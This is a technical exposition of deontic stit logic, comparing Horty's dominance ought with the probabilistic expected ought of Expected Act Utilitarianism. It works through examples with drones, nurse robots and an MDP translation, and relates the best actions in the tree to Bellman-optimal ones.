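These are Horty's terms. As Bentzen notes, game theorists often use "weak dominance" for what Horty calls strong dominance. An action is *optimal* if no other available action strongly dominates it. Horty's duty operator, the dominance ought, is then

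m/h ⊨ ⊙[α cstit: A] if and only if K ⊆ |A|_m for every optimal action K of α at m.

This is Dominance Act Utilitarianism. The optimal actions are the right ones, and the agent ought to see to it that something holds if every optimal action guarantees it. In the table, studying is the student's only optimal action, so the student ought to see to it that they study.

An agent with finitely many actions always has an optimal one. Otherwise, every action would be strongly dominated by another, and the agent could keep moving to a better action without ever repeating one, which takes infinitely many actions. If an agent may name any whole number and receives that many dollars, no action is optimal. Horty's more general definition covers such cases. Roughly, as Bartha summarises it, α ought to see to it that A if every action that fails to guarantee A is dominated by one that does. So the agent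 ought, for example, to name a number above 1,000.

In the original gambling case there are no other agents, so a single state contains all three histories. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. Since neither guarantees the other, ⊙[α cstit: gamble] and ⊙[α cstit: keep] are both false, and the agent has no duty to do either. Likewise, neither friend has a duty to go into town.

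McNamara notes that, under this ranking, an action with values {1, 0} in a single state is not "as good as itself", because 1 is greater than 0. This seems to be a problem with the wording more than the substance, since optimality depends only on strong dominance and no action strongly dominates itself.

### Which circumstances count as states

Sure-thing reasoning can go badly wrong if the cases depend on the choice. Suppose the student divides the possibilities into passing and failing. In a further example in *Session 10*, slacking is worth 6 with a pass and 2 with a fail, while studying is worth 4 and 0. Slacking is better by 2 in both cases, so the student should apparently slack. The mistake is that studying makes a pass more likely. If the chance of passing is 0.8 after studying and 0.1 after slacking, the expected values are

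study: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2
slack: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4.

Horty avoids this mistake by using only the simultaneous choices of other agents as states, on the assumption that α's choice has no influence on them. So chance never supplies a state, even when it is just as independent of α's choice. Suppose gambling is worth 10 on heads and 5 on tails, while not gambling is worth 6 on heads and 3 on tails. If another person secretly decides which side of the coin faces up, gambling dominates and the agent ought to gamble. If the coin is tossed fairly instead, there is only one state. The ranges of values for gambling (5 to 10) and not gambling (3 to 6) then overlap, so neither option dominates and the agent has no duty to gamble, although nothing of moral importance seems to have changed. Treating an independent coin toss as though it were another agent's choice could repair this case.

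### Judging an act by what others actually do

Dominance compares an agent's actions across everything the other agents might do, while Horty's orthodox act utilitarianism compares them only given what the others actually do. At an index m/h, it holds fixed the state S to which h belongs and identifies which of α's actions are optimal within S.

Two cars meet on a one-lane road with no time to brake or signal, and there is one place to pull off. If exactly one driver swerves into it, everybody is safe. Otherwise, the cars crash. If both drivers swerve, both swerves are right under Dominance Act Utilitarianism, because swerving and carrying on are both optimal for each driver. Under orthodox act utilitarianism, both swerves are wrong, because each driver would have avoided the crash by carrying on, given that the other swerved.

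Each verdict has some merit. A driver who says afterwards "I should have kept going" makes sense, but the driver couldn't have followed that advice at the time, because it depended on a choice the other driver was still making. McNamara thinks Horty's distinction matches, and perhaps explains, how people waver over such cases. Horty later proposed treating the verdicts as assessments from different standpoints, one at the moment of action and the other at a later moment. This reading also seems right for artificial agents. Someone programming a car needs a standard that applies before the other driver has chosen, whereas someone reconstructing the crash may want to know what would have prevented it.

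DAU is sometimes stricter than orthodox act utilitarianism. In a party example from *Session 10*, Rick can bring wine, snacks or nothing, and Morty can bring wine, beer or nothing. The party is worth 1 if at least one of them brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer, and 0 otherwise. Under DAU, bringing wine is each guest's only optimal action, because it guarantees a value of 1 whatever the other brings. If Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer, both break their duties under DAU, even though the party has its highest possible value. Under orthodox act utilitarianism, both act rightly, since neither could have improved the result given what the other brought.

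This agrees with Horty's theorem, reported by Bartha, that if a group's joint choice is right by the orthodox standard, then each member's part in it is right too. The converse fails for the two friends. If both stay at home, each has done the best thing given the other's choice, but the outcome would have been better if they had gone together.

### Doing without probabilities

An obvious alternative is to compare actions by their expected values. Horty doesn't do this because he thinks the probabilities of outcomes, especially those that depend on what other agents choose, are often unavailable or meaningless. He wants an account of what decision theorists call choice under uncertainty, where the agent knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, rather than choice under risk, where the probabilities are known.

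McNamara objects that dominance is too weak even for ordinary uncertainty. Suppose someone is obliged to be at an appointment and can get there only by driving, but at every junction another driver could run a red light and kill them. Arriving safely is worth 10, dying on the way is worth -100 and staying at home is worth 0. Driving is better than staying at home if the other drivers stop but worse if one of them doesn't, so neither action dominates and DAU yields no duty to keep the appointment. Since other people can interfere with almost anything, McNamara concludes that there will be "far too few dominance oughts".

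The objection does not require putting a number on the danger. McNamara's driver has no numerical probabilities either, and still ought to go. People who set out for appointments must be relying on something stronger than dominance that is not a calculation of expected value. McNamara leaves open what that is, and he grants that Horty may be right about what would be reasonable for an agent who had only a dominance model to go on.

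Bentzen offers one candidate, which is trust. A villain is holding up a victim, who can resist or stay passive, and a hero can help or not:

| | Victim resists | Victim stays passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Hero helps** | 4 | 3 |
| **Hero does not help** | 1 | 2 |

Helping is the hero's only optimal action. The victim has no duty under DAU, because resisting is better if the hero helps and worse if not. But if the victim trusts the hero not to take a dominated action, the bottom row can be ignored, and resisting (4) is better than staying passive (3). Bentzen repeats this step, removing all strongly dominated actions in each round, and proves that further rounds may add duties but never remove them.

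The same step works for a simple version of the junction. If the appointment-keeper drives, the other driver does better to stop than to run the light, and if the appointment-keeper stays at home, it makes no difference. Running the light is therefore a dominated action. Once that action is removed, the appointment-keeper ought to drive. But if running the light on an empty road would save the other driver a minute, and that minute has any value, running it is no longer dominated and the duty disappears again. Trusting other agents to avoid dominated actions also doesn't rule out a burst tyre, because no agent chooses it.

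The driving objection shows that DAU is incomplete, but not that the duties it yields are mistaken. Under any stronger ranking that respects strong dominance, the best actions are among Horty's optimal ones. They therefore guarantee whatever all the optimal actions guarantee, so every DAU duty still holds, and there may be others. Horty's case against probabilities is a good reason not to make every duty depend on them, but not a reason to ignore them when they are known. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, who applied DAU to self-driving cars, present it as the deontic logic of utility maximisation in non-deterministic systems. In many such systems, engineers can measure at least some of the probabilities.

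The drone at the corner shows the problem with ignoring probabilities. A history has value 0 if the drone enters the playground at the next step, 10 if it enters the street, 8 if it stays in the air at the corner and 5 if it lands. *Ahead* and *around* can each lead to the playground, the street or the corner, so both have the values {0, 10, 8}, while *land* has {5}. No action dominates another, so all three are optimal. DAU therefore gives the drone no duty to avoid *ahead*, although *ahead* leads to the playground with probability 0.7 and *around* does so with probability 0.1. Swapping those two probabilities would not change any DAU duty.

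## The expected ought and its logic

Weighting each outcome by its probability is enough to rank the drone's three actions. With the same values as before, *ahead* is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6, *around* is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.6, and *land* is worth 5, so *around* is best. Swapping the probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 would make *ahead* best instead. Expected Act Utilitarianism derives duties from this kind of ranking. It keeps Horty's tree, his agency operator and the form of his definition of "ought", and changes only the rule that selects the best actions.

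### The language

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give EAU the following grammar, in which φ is any PCTL formula and α any agent:

A := φ | ¬A | A ∧ A | [α cstit: A] | ⊗[α cstit: A]

The last form is the expected ought, "α ought to see to it that A". The symbol ⊗ is always followed by a cstit formula, so EAU has no counterpart to Horty's agentless "it ought to be that A". Prohibitions and permissions are defined from obligations in the usual way.

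In the paper's example, α is a nurse robot. ⊗[α cstit: ¬speed] means that the robot ought to choose not to move fast. ⊗[α cstit: P≥0.1(G ¬speed)] is much weaker, and means that the robot ought to ensure at least a 10% chance that it never speeds. The operators can also be nested, so ⊗[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] means that an agent ought to refrain from guaranteeing A. The agent can fulfil this duty even if A then happens by luck.

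### The quality of an action

EAU adds probabilities to the tree. Pr(m′|m) is the chance that the agent gets from m to the next moment m′ when it takes the action that leads there. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

The quality Q(K) of an action K is its expected value. If no later choice can affect the expected value, then

Q(K) = Σ Pr(h|m) × Value(h), summing over the histories h in K.

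If later choices do matter, the definition works backwards from them:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × max Q(K′), where the sum is over the moments m′ that can immediately follow K, and the maximum is over the agent's actions K′ at m′.

So an action's quality depends on the best use the agent could make of the choices it leads to. When Value is a discounted sum of rewards in an MDP, the highest-quality actions are the Bellman-optimal ones.

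If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every particular infinite history of results has probability 0, so adding up the probabilities of single histories doesn't work. Makarova and Abbas therefore assign probabilities to sets of histories that share a finite beginning. They still write Q(K) as a sum over single histories, which is fine for small finite trees, but the general case requires an integral.

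The best actions at m are those that no other action beats:

E-Optimal^m_α = {K ∈ Choice^m_α : there is no K′ ∈ Choice^m_α with Q(K) < Q(K′)}.

The truth condition for the expected ought then has the same shape as Horty's:

m/h ⊨ ⊗[α cstit: A] if and only if K ⊆ |A|_m for every K in E-Optimal^m_α.

The history h does not appear on the right-hand side, so an agent has the same duties on every history through m, including histories on which it violates them.

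### A tree with five histories

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a small tree, which their 2024 paper reprints with corrected action labels. The outcome labels A, B, H and T can be read as "the agent abstains", "the agent bets", heads and tails. At m, the agent can bet at once on a fair coin (K2) or wait (K1). If it waits, it is certain to reach m′, where it can abstain (K3) or bet on a biased coin with lower prizes (K4).

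| History | Choice at m | Choice at m′ | Outcome | Chance, given the choices | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | K1 | K3 | A | 1 | 7 |
| h2 | K1 | K4 | B and H | 0.7 | 8 |
| h3 | K1 | K4 | B and T | 0.3 | 4 |
| h4 | K2 | none | B and H | 0.5 | 10 |
| h5 | K2 | none | B and T | 0.5 | 5 |

The calculation starts at m′:

Q(K3) = 7
Q(K4) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

Abstaining is better there, so waiting inherits its value. At m,

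Q(K1) = 1 × max{7, 6.8} = 7
Q(K2) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

K2 is the only best action at m. B is true on both of K2's histories, so ⊗[α cstit: B] holds at m, and the agent ought to bet.

If the agent waits instead, the only best action at m′ is K3, which guarantees both A and ¬B. The agent has broken its duty to bet, and now it ought to see to it that it does not bet. The two duties don't contradict each other, because they belong to different moments with different options.

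Dominance gives no such duty at m. No other agent is present, so dominance compares K1's values {7, 8, 4} with K2's values {10, 5}. Some of K1's values are higher than 5 and all are lower than 10, so neither action dominates. Both are optimal in Horty's sense, and K1 does not guarantee B, so ⊙[α cstit: B] is false. It would remain false even if everyone knew that the agent would abstain after waiting, since 7 lies between 5 and 10.

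The extra duty depends on probabilities and on the sizes of the values, neither of which DAU needs. If the chance of heads after K2 were q instead of 0.5, Q(K2) would be 5 + 5q, and the duty to bet would disappear once q fell to 0.4. If the best prize were 8.5 instead of 10, every history would keep its place in the order, so all of Horty's duties would stay the same. But Q(K2) would fall to 6.75, below 7, and the agent would no longer have a duty to bet. In EAU, someone has to decide how much better one history is than another, and an error of 1.5 in this example can remove or create a duty.

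### Guaranteeing a probability

At m/h4 the agent bets and gets heads. It has seen to it that B, but not that H, because K2 also contains h5. But it has seen to it that P≥0.5(H). When an outcome depends on chance, a bound on its probability is often the most an agent can guarantee.

P≥0.5(H) must concern the probability of heads *given the action that h belongs to*. If the bound covered everything the agent might still choose at m, the formula would be false there, because the agent could wait and then abstain, and K2 could not guarantee it. The algorithm in the 2022 paper works this way, since it tests each best action in a copy of the model where that is the only action available at the start.

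The bound has to hold whatever the later choices are. Waiting guarantees P≤0.7(H), because the chance of heads is 0 if the agent abstains at m′ and 0.7 if it bets. For the same reason, waiting guarantees neither P≥0.7(H) nor P<0.7(H). Waiting does guarantee ¬P≥0.7(H), so requiring only that would not rule out a high chance of heads. A designer who wants to rule it out must require P<0.7(H).

A bound has the same truth value on every history in an action, so an agent meets a bound if and only if it sees to it that the bound holds. The drone may get past the playground by luck, but whether its choice at the corner is safe doesn't depend on luck.

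Probability bounds also let an agent fulfil two duties whose outcomes cannot occur together. At m, the agent ought to ensure P≥0.5(H) and ought to ensure P≥0.5(T), since K2 guarantees both. But heads and tails exclude each other, so no action gives their conjunction a positive probability. A designer who needs two outcomes to occur together has to put their conjunction inside the bound.

### Bets and appointments

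In Horty's gambling case, let p be the probability of winning. Gambling is worth 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p, and keeping the $5 is worth 5. The agent ought to gamble if p is above 1/2 and ought to keep the money if p is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the two actions are equally good, so it has neither duty. Under the Meinong-Chisholm thesis, the agent had a duty to gamble for any positive p, while under DAU it had no duty for any p between 0 and 1.

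The size of the loss now counts as well. If losing were worth -20, gambling would be worth 30p − 20, and the agent ought to gamble only if the probability of winning was above 5/6. For Bartha's energy research, suppose that success is worth 10, a nuclear disaster -1,000,000 and a refusal 0. The authorities ought to allow the research only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100,001.

At p = 0.51 the agent ought to gamble, even though it has a 49% chance of ending up with nothing. Many careful people would keep the $5. EAU can agree with them only if the outcomes are given different values. For example, if having no money is worth -5, the probability above which the agent ought to gamble rises to 2/3. Without such a change, Q(K) is the same for a safe 5 as for an even chance of 10 or 0.

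EAU also gives McNamara's driver a duty. Arriving is worth 10, dying on the way -100 and staying at home 0, so with a chance q of a fatal crash, driving has an expected value of 10 − 110q. The driver ought to set out whenever q is below 1/11. A risk near 1/11 is far too high to accept for an appointment, so -100 greatly understates how bad dying is. The driver ought to drive, and ought to make arriving at least 1 − q likely, but has no duty in EAU to *keep* the appointment, because driving doesn't guarantee arriving. This departs from how people talk about promises, although it may be all that anyone can reasonably ask of a driver. McNamara's complaint that real drivers have no such number q also still stands.

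### Principles that any set of best actions satisfies

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove several principles to check that the logic supports acceptable inferences. The proofs become short if we let R_α be the set of histories that belong to at least one of α's best actions at m. Then α ought to see to it that A exactly when R_α ⊆ |A|_m.

- **Equivalence.** If A and B are true at exactly the same indices, a duty to see to one is a duty to see to the other. |A|_m and |B|_m are the same set, so R_α lies inside both or neither.
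- **Conjunction.** ⊗[α cstit: A ∧ B] ↔ ⊗[α cstit: A] ∧ ⊗[α cstit: B]. R_α lies inside |A|_m ∩ |B|_m if and only if it lies inside each of them.
- **Necessary truths.** ⊗[α cstit: ⊤], where ⊤ is any logical truth. |⊤|_m contains every history through m, so it contains R_α.
- **Ought implies can.** ⊗[α cstit: A] → ◇[α cstit: A]. Take any best action K and any history h in it. K guarantees A, so α sees to it that A at m/h.
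- **No conflict within an agent.** ¬(⊗[α cstit: A] ∧ ⊗[α cstit: ¬A]). Otherwise A and ¬A would both be true on every history in R_α, and R_α contains at least one.
- **No conflict between agents.** ¬(⊗[α cstit: A] ∧ ⊗[β cstit: ¬A]). Take a best action of each agent. By independence, some history belongs to both actions, and A and ¬A would both be true on it.

Some copies of the 2022 paper print "ought implies can" without the ◇, as ⊗[α cstit: A] → [α cstit: A]. That would mean that agents always do what they ought to do. The five-history tree is a counterexample, since at m/h1 the agent ought to bet and does not. The paper's proof needs only that some available action guarantees A, so the consequent should be ◇[α cstit: A]. EAU's grammar has no symbol for historical possibility, so stating the principle requires adding ◇.

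None of these proofs uses a probability or a value. Equivalence, conjunction and necessary truths hold even if R_α is empty. The other three require only that at least one action counts as best, which is certain when the agent has finitely many actions, and the last also requires independence. DAU satisfies all six principles for the same reason, and so would a logic in which agents ought to take the action of *lowest* expected value. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) leaves utilities out of its models entirely, yet one of its logics is equivalent to the logic of Horty's dominance ought. The principles are worth having, but satisfying them is no evidence that expected value is the right way to rank actions.

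The choice between dominance and expected value does matter when actions become unavailable. Let K have the single value 2, K′ the single value 1 and K″ the values 0 and 5, and let A be true on K and K″ but not on K′. Under dominance, K beats K′, and K″ is unranked against both. K and K″ are therefore optimal, and the agent ought to see to it that A. If K becomes unavailable, K′ becomes optimal and the duty lapses, even though K″ is still available and optimal. Under expected value, every duty survives as long as one of the best actions remains, because any action that is then optimal was already optimal before. This difference would appear in the logic itself if it included conditional duties, such as "if you don't do K, you ought to do this", which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave to future work.

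The absence of conflict between agents' duties also doesn't guarantee a good outcome when every agent does its duty. Suppose two drivers are each deciding whether to head for the last parking space. The outcome is worth 10 if exactly one of them goes, 0 if neither does and −5 if both go and collide. For each driver, the probability that the other goes is 0.1. Going has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 and holding back has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so both drivers ought to go. These duties don't conflict in the logic, because "the first driver goes" and "the second driver goes" are compatible, but the drivers collide if they both do their duty.

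### Duties that ask for nothing, and duties nobody assigned

The principle of necessary truths implies that the drone ought to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4. More generally, an agent ought to see to everything that is already settled. The philosopher von Wright rejected such duties. Van Berkel cites his example of a command to open a window or keep it closed, which demands nothing of anyone. Such duties are also a practical nuisance for EAU. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated valid duties at random for a small grid world, most were trivially met.

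Van Berkel and Lyon offer a repair modelled on the deliberative stit. A *deliberative* obligation adds the condition that A might be false:

⊗[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇¬A.

This removes duties to settled truths and keeps most of the logic. Agents still have no conflicting duties, and two deliberative duties still combine into one. But a deliberative duty to see to A ∧ B no longer implies a deliberative duty to see to A, because A may be settled even when A ∧ B is not.

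The repair doesn't remove a stranger kind of duty. The drone's best action at the corner is *around*, which has a 0.1 chance of slipping into the playground. *Around* therefore guarantees P≥0.1(X playground), so the drone ought to see to it that it has at least a 10% chance of being over the playground at the next moment. This duty is not trivial, since landing would reduce the chance to 0. Yet nobody would give it to a drone. The 10% chance is a side effect of the best action, but the definition treats everything the best actions guarantee alike, whether it is the reason they are best or a drawback.

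Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a duty as a necessary condition of the optimal actions. On that reading, the result is true and fairly harmless, because a drone that acts optimally will run that risk. They count on such discoveries, and suggest that a designer who checks that the nurse robot ought to help a patient might be surprised to find that it also has an obligation to speed off afterwards with probability at least 0.4. This is useful to know, but calling it an obligation could lead the designer to think that the robot would do wrong by walking slowly, when speeding may only be the most efficient way to reach the next bed.

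### Posting the letter or burning it

Ross's paradox arises in EAU even without probabilities. Suppose that posting a letter is worth 10, leaving it in a drawer 3 and burning it 0. Posting is the best action. It guarantees that the agent posts the letter, and therefore that the agent posts or burns it. So the agent ought to see to it that it posts or burns the letter. The deliberative version gives the same result, because the agent could do neither by leaving the letter in the drawer.

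This is odd because it suggests that burning the letter would be one way of doing one's duty. In EAU, burning it would fulfil the duty to post or burn but break the duty to post. The strongest duty at a moment is to take one of the best actions. Every other duty is a weaker consequence of that one, much as "someone is in the house" is a consequence of "the plumber is in the house". An agent acts rightly only if it takes a best action, so fulfilling a weaker duty is not enough.

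That seems a good enough answer for the logic, but a tool that reports only that a robot ought to post or burn the letter would badly mislead its users, even though the report is correct. Probability bounds produce many such weak duties. The drone's duty to be outside the playground with probability at least 0.9 implies the same duty for every lower probability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas notice this in their tool and suggest having it search for the tightest bounds.

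One can also change the logic. Van Berkel blocks Ross's inference by dropping *monotonicity*, the principle that a duty to see to A ∧ B implies a duty to see to each. This has a serious drawback, since a duty to post the letter and lock the door then no longer implies a duty to lock the door. To recover some of the lost inferences, he considers a restricted principle, on which B is obligatory if A is obligatory, it is settled that A implies B, and B itself is not settled. The restriction rules out duties to trivial truths, but Ross's paradox returns when the agent could leave the letter in the drawer, because it is settled that posting implies posting or burning, and posting or burning is not itself settled.

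### Moral dilemmas

A moral dilemma, in the strict sense, is a case in which someone ought to do a thing and also ought not to do it. The philosopher E. J. Lemmon called such cases "a nasty fact about human life" and used them in 1962 to argue against "ought implies can". In outline, he argued that if an agent ought to see to A and ought to see to ¬A, then it ought to see to A ∧ ¬A. If ought implies can, A ∧ ¬A is possible, which is absurd. Since dilemmas do occur, Lemmon concluded, ought doesn't imply can.

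Van Berkel traces the problem to the step that combines the two duties. Without that step, each duty can concern something possible, and nothing absurd follows. He proves that "ought implies can" and "there are no dilemmas" are logically independent in his weaker stit logics. He also describes an intermediate option, in which duties combine only when the agent can fulfil both at once. When it cannot, a further principle requires it to fulfil at least one.

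EAU combines duties without restriction, so it has no dilemmas. Suppose a rescue robot can carry only one of two patients out of a burning ward, and that each rescue is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. The two rescues are tied for best, so the robot ought to see to it that one patient or the other gets out, but it has no duty to rescue either one in particular. In van Berkel's logic, it could have a duty to rescue each patient as well as a duty to rescue at least one. The robot should behave the same way under both accounts, but they differ on whether the patient left behind had a claim on it.

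Someone choosing a robot's action probably doesn't need the extra duties. They matter more afterwards, because an unmet claim is a reason to apologise or to send another robot. EAU can make a second attempt obligatory at the next moment by giving higher values to the histories that contain it, but it cannot represent the earlier claim that makes the second attempt appropriate.

Very small differences also break ties. If one rescue is worth 10.001, the robot ought to save that patient, and saving the other violates a duty, as saving neither does. When the probabilities are estimates, such a difference may be noise. A modest fix would be to count as best every action whose quality is within some margin of the highest. All six principles would still hold, since the set of best actions would still be non-empty, but someone would have to choose the margin. With a margin of 1, the five-history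 tree would no longer yield a duty to bet, because 7 is within 1 of 7.5.

### What "can" might mean

Philosophers have understood "ought implies can" in many ways, mostly because they interpret "can" differently. Van Berkel and Lyon collect ten readings and express each in stit logic. In the table, ⊗A is short for ⊗[α cstit: A] and [α]A for [α cstit: A]. The last column shows whether each reading is valid for the expected ought.

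| Ought implies ... | If ⊗A, then | Valid in EAU? |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ¬⊗¬A | yes |
| actual possibility | ◇A | yes |
| ability | ◇[α]A | yes |
| violability | ◇¬A | no |
| refrainability | ◇[α]¬[α]A | no |
| opportunity | ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | no |
| ability and opportunity | ◇[α]A ∧ ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | no |
| control | ◇[α]A ∧ ◇[α]¬A | no |
| normatively can | ⊗◇A | yes |
| normatively able | ⊗◇[α]A | yes |

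Logical possibility requires only that an agent's duties not contradict each other. Actual possibility rules out a duty to open a window that is jammed shut, but still allows a duty to bring about a lunar eclipse on a night when one is due. Ability rules out that duty too, because no choice of the agent's guarantees the eclipse. Horty's theory implies the ability reading, and EAU inherits it. Anyone who accepts this reading must also accept the two weaker ones, a requirement that van Berkel and Lyon call an endorsement principle.

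Violability and refrainability are equivalent in stit logic, although they look different because, whatever the agent does, a gust of wind might close a window that the agent ought to keep open. If A is false on some history, the agent's action on that history doesn't guarantee A, and so it guarantees that the agent does not see to it that A. In EAU, violability, refrainability, opportunity, and the combination of ability and opportunity fail only because of duties to settled truths. Deliberative obligations satisfy all four.

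People who find the ordinary principle that "ought implies can" too strong may instead adopt one of two normative readings, that A ought to be possible or that the agent ought to be able to bring A about. These readings add nothing in EAU, because whether an agent is able to do something is settled at each moment, and the agent ought to see to whatever is settled.

Control, the most demanding reading, requires that the agent could also guarantee the opposite of what it ought to do. This can fail even for nontrivial duties. In the five-history tree, the agent ought to bet and is free to wait, but waiting doesn't guarantee that it never bets, because it might still choose K4 at m′. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore define a stronger deliberative obligation that requires control.

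An agent has control over a duty to meet a probability bound whenever it can break that duty. Each action either meets the bound on all its histories or misses it on all of them, so an agent that can miss the bound can guarantee missing it. At the corner, *around* guarantees a 0.9 chance of staying out of the playground at the next step, and *ahead* guarantees a lower chance. The drone has complete control over whether it fulfills this duty, even though a slip in either direction may decide where it ends up.

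## Interpreting the logic over a Markov decision process

The trees so far were small enough to draw by hand, with a value at the end of every branch. An engineer who trains an agent starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states and rewards but no branches. Using EAU to assign duties to such an agent requires turning the MDP into a tree and showing that the best actions in the tree are the ones a reward-maximising agent would take.

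### From states to moments

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat the tree as a roll-out of the process. The root is the agent's first visit to the initial state, and every later visit to any state is a new moment. The rest of the translation follows from this:

| In the MDP | In the tree |
|---|---|
| a visit to state s | a moment m, with the labels of s |
| an action a available in s | an action token K at m |
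| the transition probability T(s, a, s′) | the probability Pr(m′\|m) |
| a complete run | a history h |
| the discounted sum of rewards on the run | Value(h) |

A run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … has the value R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. Discounting always starts at the root, even for formulas evaluated at later moments.

One can make "a new moment for every visit" exact by defining a moment as the complete record of states and actions so far, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … sₙ. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, use such records as the states of the Markov chain that a policy induces, because a policy may depend on the whole past.

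In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead identified a moment with a pair of a state and a time, which merges runs that should be distinct. Suppose a robot at its dock either waits, or tries to leave and finds the door shut. In both cases it is at the dock one step later, so the pair is the same. The two runs would then be a single history that belongs to two actions, but the actions at a moment must not overlap. Recording the actions keeps the runs distinct. It also ensures no choice between undivided histories, since two runs that share a later record must contain the same earlier actions.

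The other constraint on choices, independence of agents, has no work to do here because the tree has only one agent.

### A robot with two states

Suppose a nurse robot is always either at its dock or in the ward. The reward is 1 at the dock and 5 in the ward, and γ is 0.9. At the dock the robot can *wait*, which keeps it there, or *go*, which takes it to the ward with probability 0.8 and leaves it at the dock with probability 0.2. In the ward its only action is *work*, after which it is equally likely to be in the ward or at the dock. If the robot starts at the dock and we stop counting after two steps, there are eight histories:

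| History | First action | Next state | Second action | Last state | Chance, given the actions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | *wait* | dock | *wait* | dock | 1 | 2.71 |
| h2 | *wait* | dock | *go* | ward | 0.8 | 5.95 |
| h3 | *wait* | dock | *go* | dock | 0.2 | 2.71 |
| h4 | *go* | ward | *work* | ward | 0.4 | 9.55 |
| h5 | *go* | ward | *work* | dock | 0.4 | 6.31 |
| h6 | *go* | dock | *wait* | dock | 0.2 | 2.71 |
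| h7 | *go* | dock | *go* | ward | 0.16 | 5.95 |
| h8 | *go* | dock | *go* | dock | 0.04 | 2.71 |

The value of h4, for example, is 1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 9.55. After one step there are three moments: the dock after waiting, the ward, and the dock after a failed attempt to leave. The two dock moments are the same state of the MDP. At either of them, waiting is worth 2.71 and going is worth 0.8 × 5.95 + 0.2 × 2.71 = 5.302. Working in the ward is worth 0.5 × 9.55 + 0.5 × 6.31 = 7.93. At the root,

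Q(*wait*) = 1 × 5.302 = 5.302
Q(*go*) = 0.8 × 7.93 + 0.2 × 5.302 ≈ 7.404.

*Go* is the only best action, so the robot ought to make it at least 80% likely that it is in the ward at the next moment.

Bellman's method counts only future rewards. With one step left, going is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, waiting is worth 1 and working is worth 3. Being at the dock with one step left is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 4.78, and being in the ward is worth 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7. With two steps left, waiting is worth 4.78 and going is worth 0.8 × 7.7 + 0.2 × 4.78 = 7.116. These values differ from those in the tree, but *go* again has the higher value.

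### Best in the tree, Bellman-optimal in the MDP

A simple formula connects the two sets of numbers. Let q(s, a) be the expected optimal value of the next state when the agent takes action a in s:

q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) V∗(s′), summing over next states s′.

The Bellman-optimal actions in s are those with the highest q(s, a). Now take a moment m that is n steps after the root, with the agent in state s. Let G(m) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γⁿR(s) be the discounted rewards that it has received so far. If K is the token of action a at m, then

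Q(K) = G(m) + γⁿ⁺¹ q(s, a).

To prove this, work backwards. Suppose the formula holds at each moment m′ that can follow K. If the state at m′ is s′, the best action there has quality

G(m′) + γⁿ⁺² max q(s′, a′) = G(m) + γⁿ⁺¹ [R(s′) + γ max q(s′, a′)].

The expression in square brackets is V∗(s′) by Bellman's equation. Averaging over s′ with the weights T(s, a, s′) gives the formula for K. In a finite tree, the argument starts from the last choices, and V∗ and q also depend on how many steps are left. In an infinite tree, the argument starts far enough down that discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible.

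At m, the past rewards G(m) add the same amount to every action's quality, and the accumulated discount γⁿ⁺¹ multiplies every difference between actions by the same positive number. Neither changes which actions are best, so an action is best in the tree exactly when it is Bellman-optimal in the MDP. At the root of the robot's tree, for instance, actions with MDP values of 4.78 and 7.116 have qualities of 1 + 0.9 × 4.78 = 5.302 and 1 + 0.9 × 7.116 ≈ 7.404, so their order is the same.

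Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reach this result by rewriting EAU's recursion so that it gathers rewards step by step:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) (R(m′) + γ max Q(K′)).

This is not quite the same quantity as in the original definition, although the paper presents it as such. For a robot that goes after a failed first attempt, it gives 4.2, while the original definition gives 5.302. The ranking is the same, and duties depend only on the ranking.

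The difference in scale would matter to a designer who counts actions nearly tied for best as best too. If the robot's process never ends, going is worth about 2.52 more than waiting on Bellman's scale at every visit to the dock. In the tree, the gap is 2.52 × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which is below 0.1 from the thirtieth step onwards. With a margin of 0.1 on Q(K), the robot would start with a duty to go and lose it after thirty steps, although its situation at the dock had not changed. The margin should be applied on Bellman's scale instead, where the gap stays the same.

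The result also depends on Value being a discounted sum. With a discounted sum over an endless run, the robot has the same best actions on every visit to the dock, whatever it did before. Suppose instead that a run is worth 1 if the robot visits the ward within its first ten steps and 0 otherwise. If the robot is at the dock after five steps, going is the best action if it has not yet been to the ward, but waiting and going tie if it has. With a discounted sum, the best actions at the dock stay the same even after the robot has broken a duty. So if it ought to apologise to a patient it has let down, the designer has to include the lapse in the state, by splitting "dock" into "dock" and "dock with an apology owing".

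### The probability of a single history

If the nurse robot always goes when it is at the dock, each history has probability 0, like any one infinite sequence of coin tosses, because no step has a probability above 0.8. Summing probability times value over histories then gives 0, although the policy's expected discounted reward from the dock is about 32.7. If the robot always waits, there is only one history, with probability 1 and value 10. Taken literally, the 2022 sum over histories would therefore rank always waiting above always going.

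The sum does work for the drone in the toy city, because chance plays no part once the drone has left the corner. A run in which the drone bumps into a wall k times and then enters the playground has probability 0.2ᵏ × 0.7, and the probabilities of all the runs under *ahead* add up to 1. The problem arises when chance continues to affect a run indefinitely.

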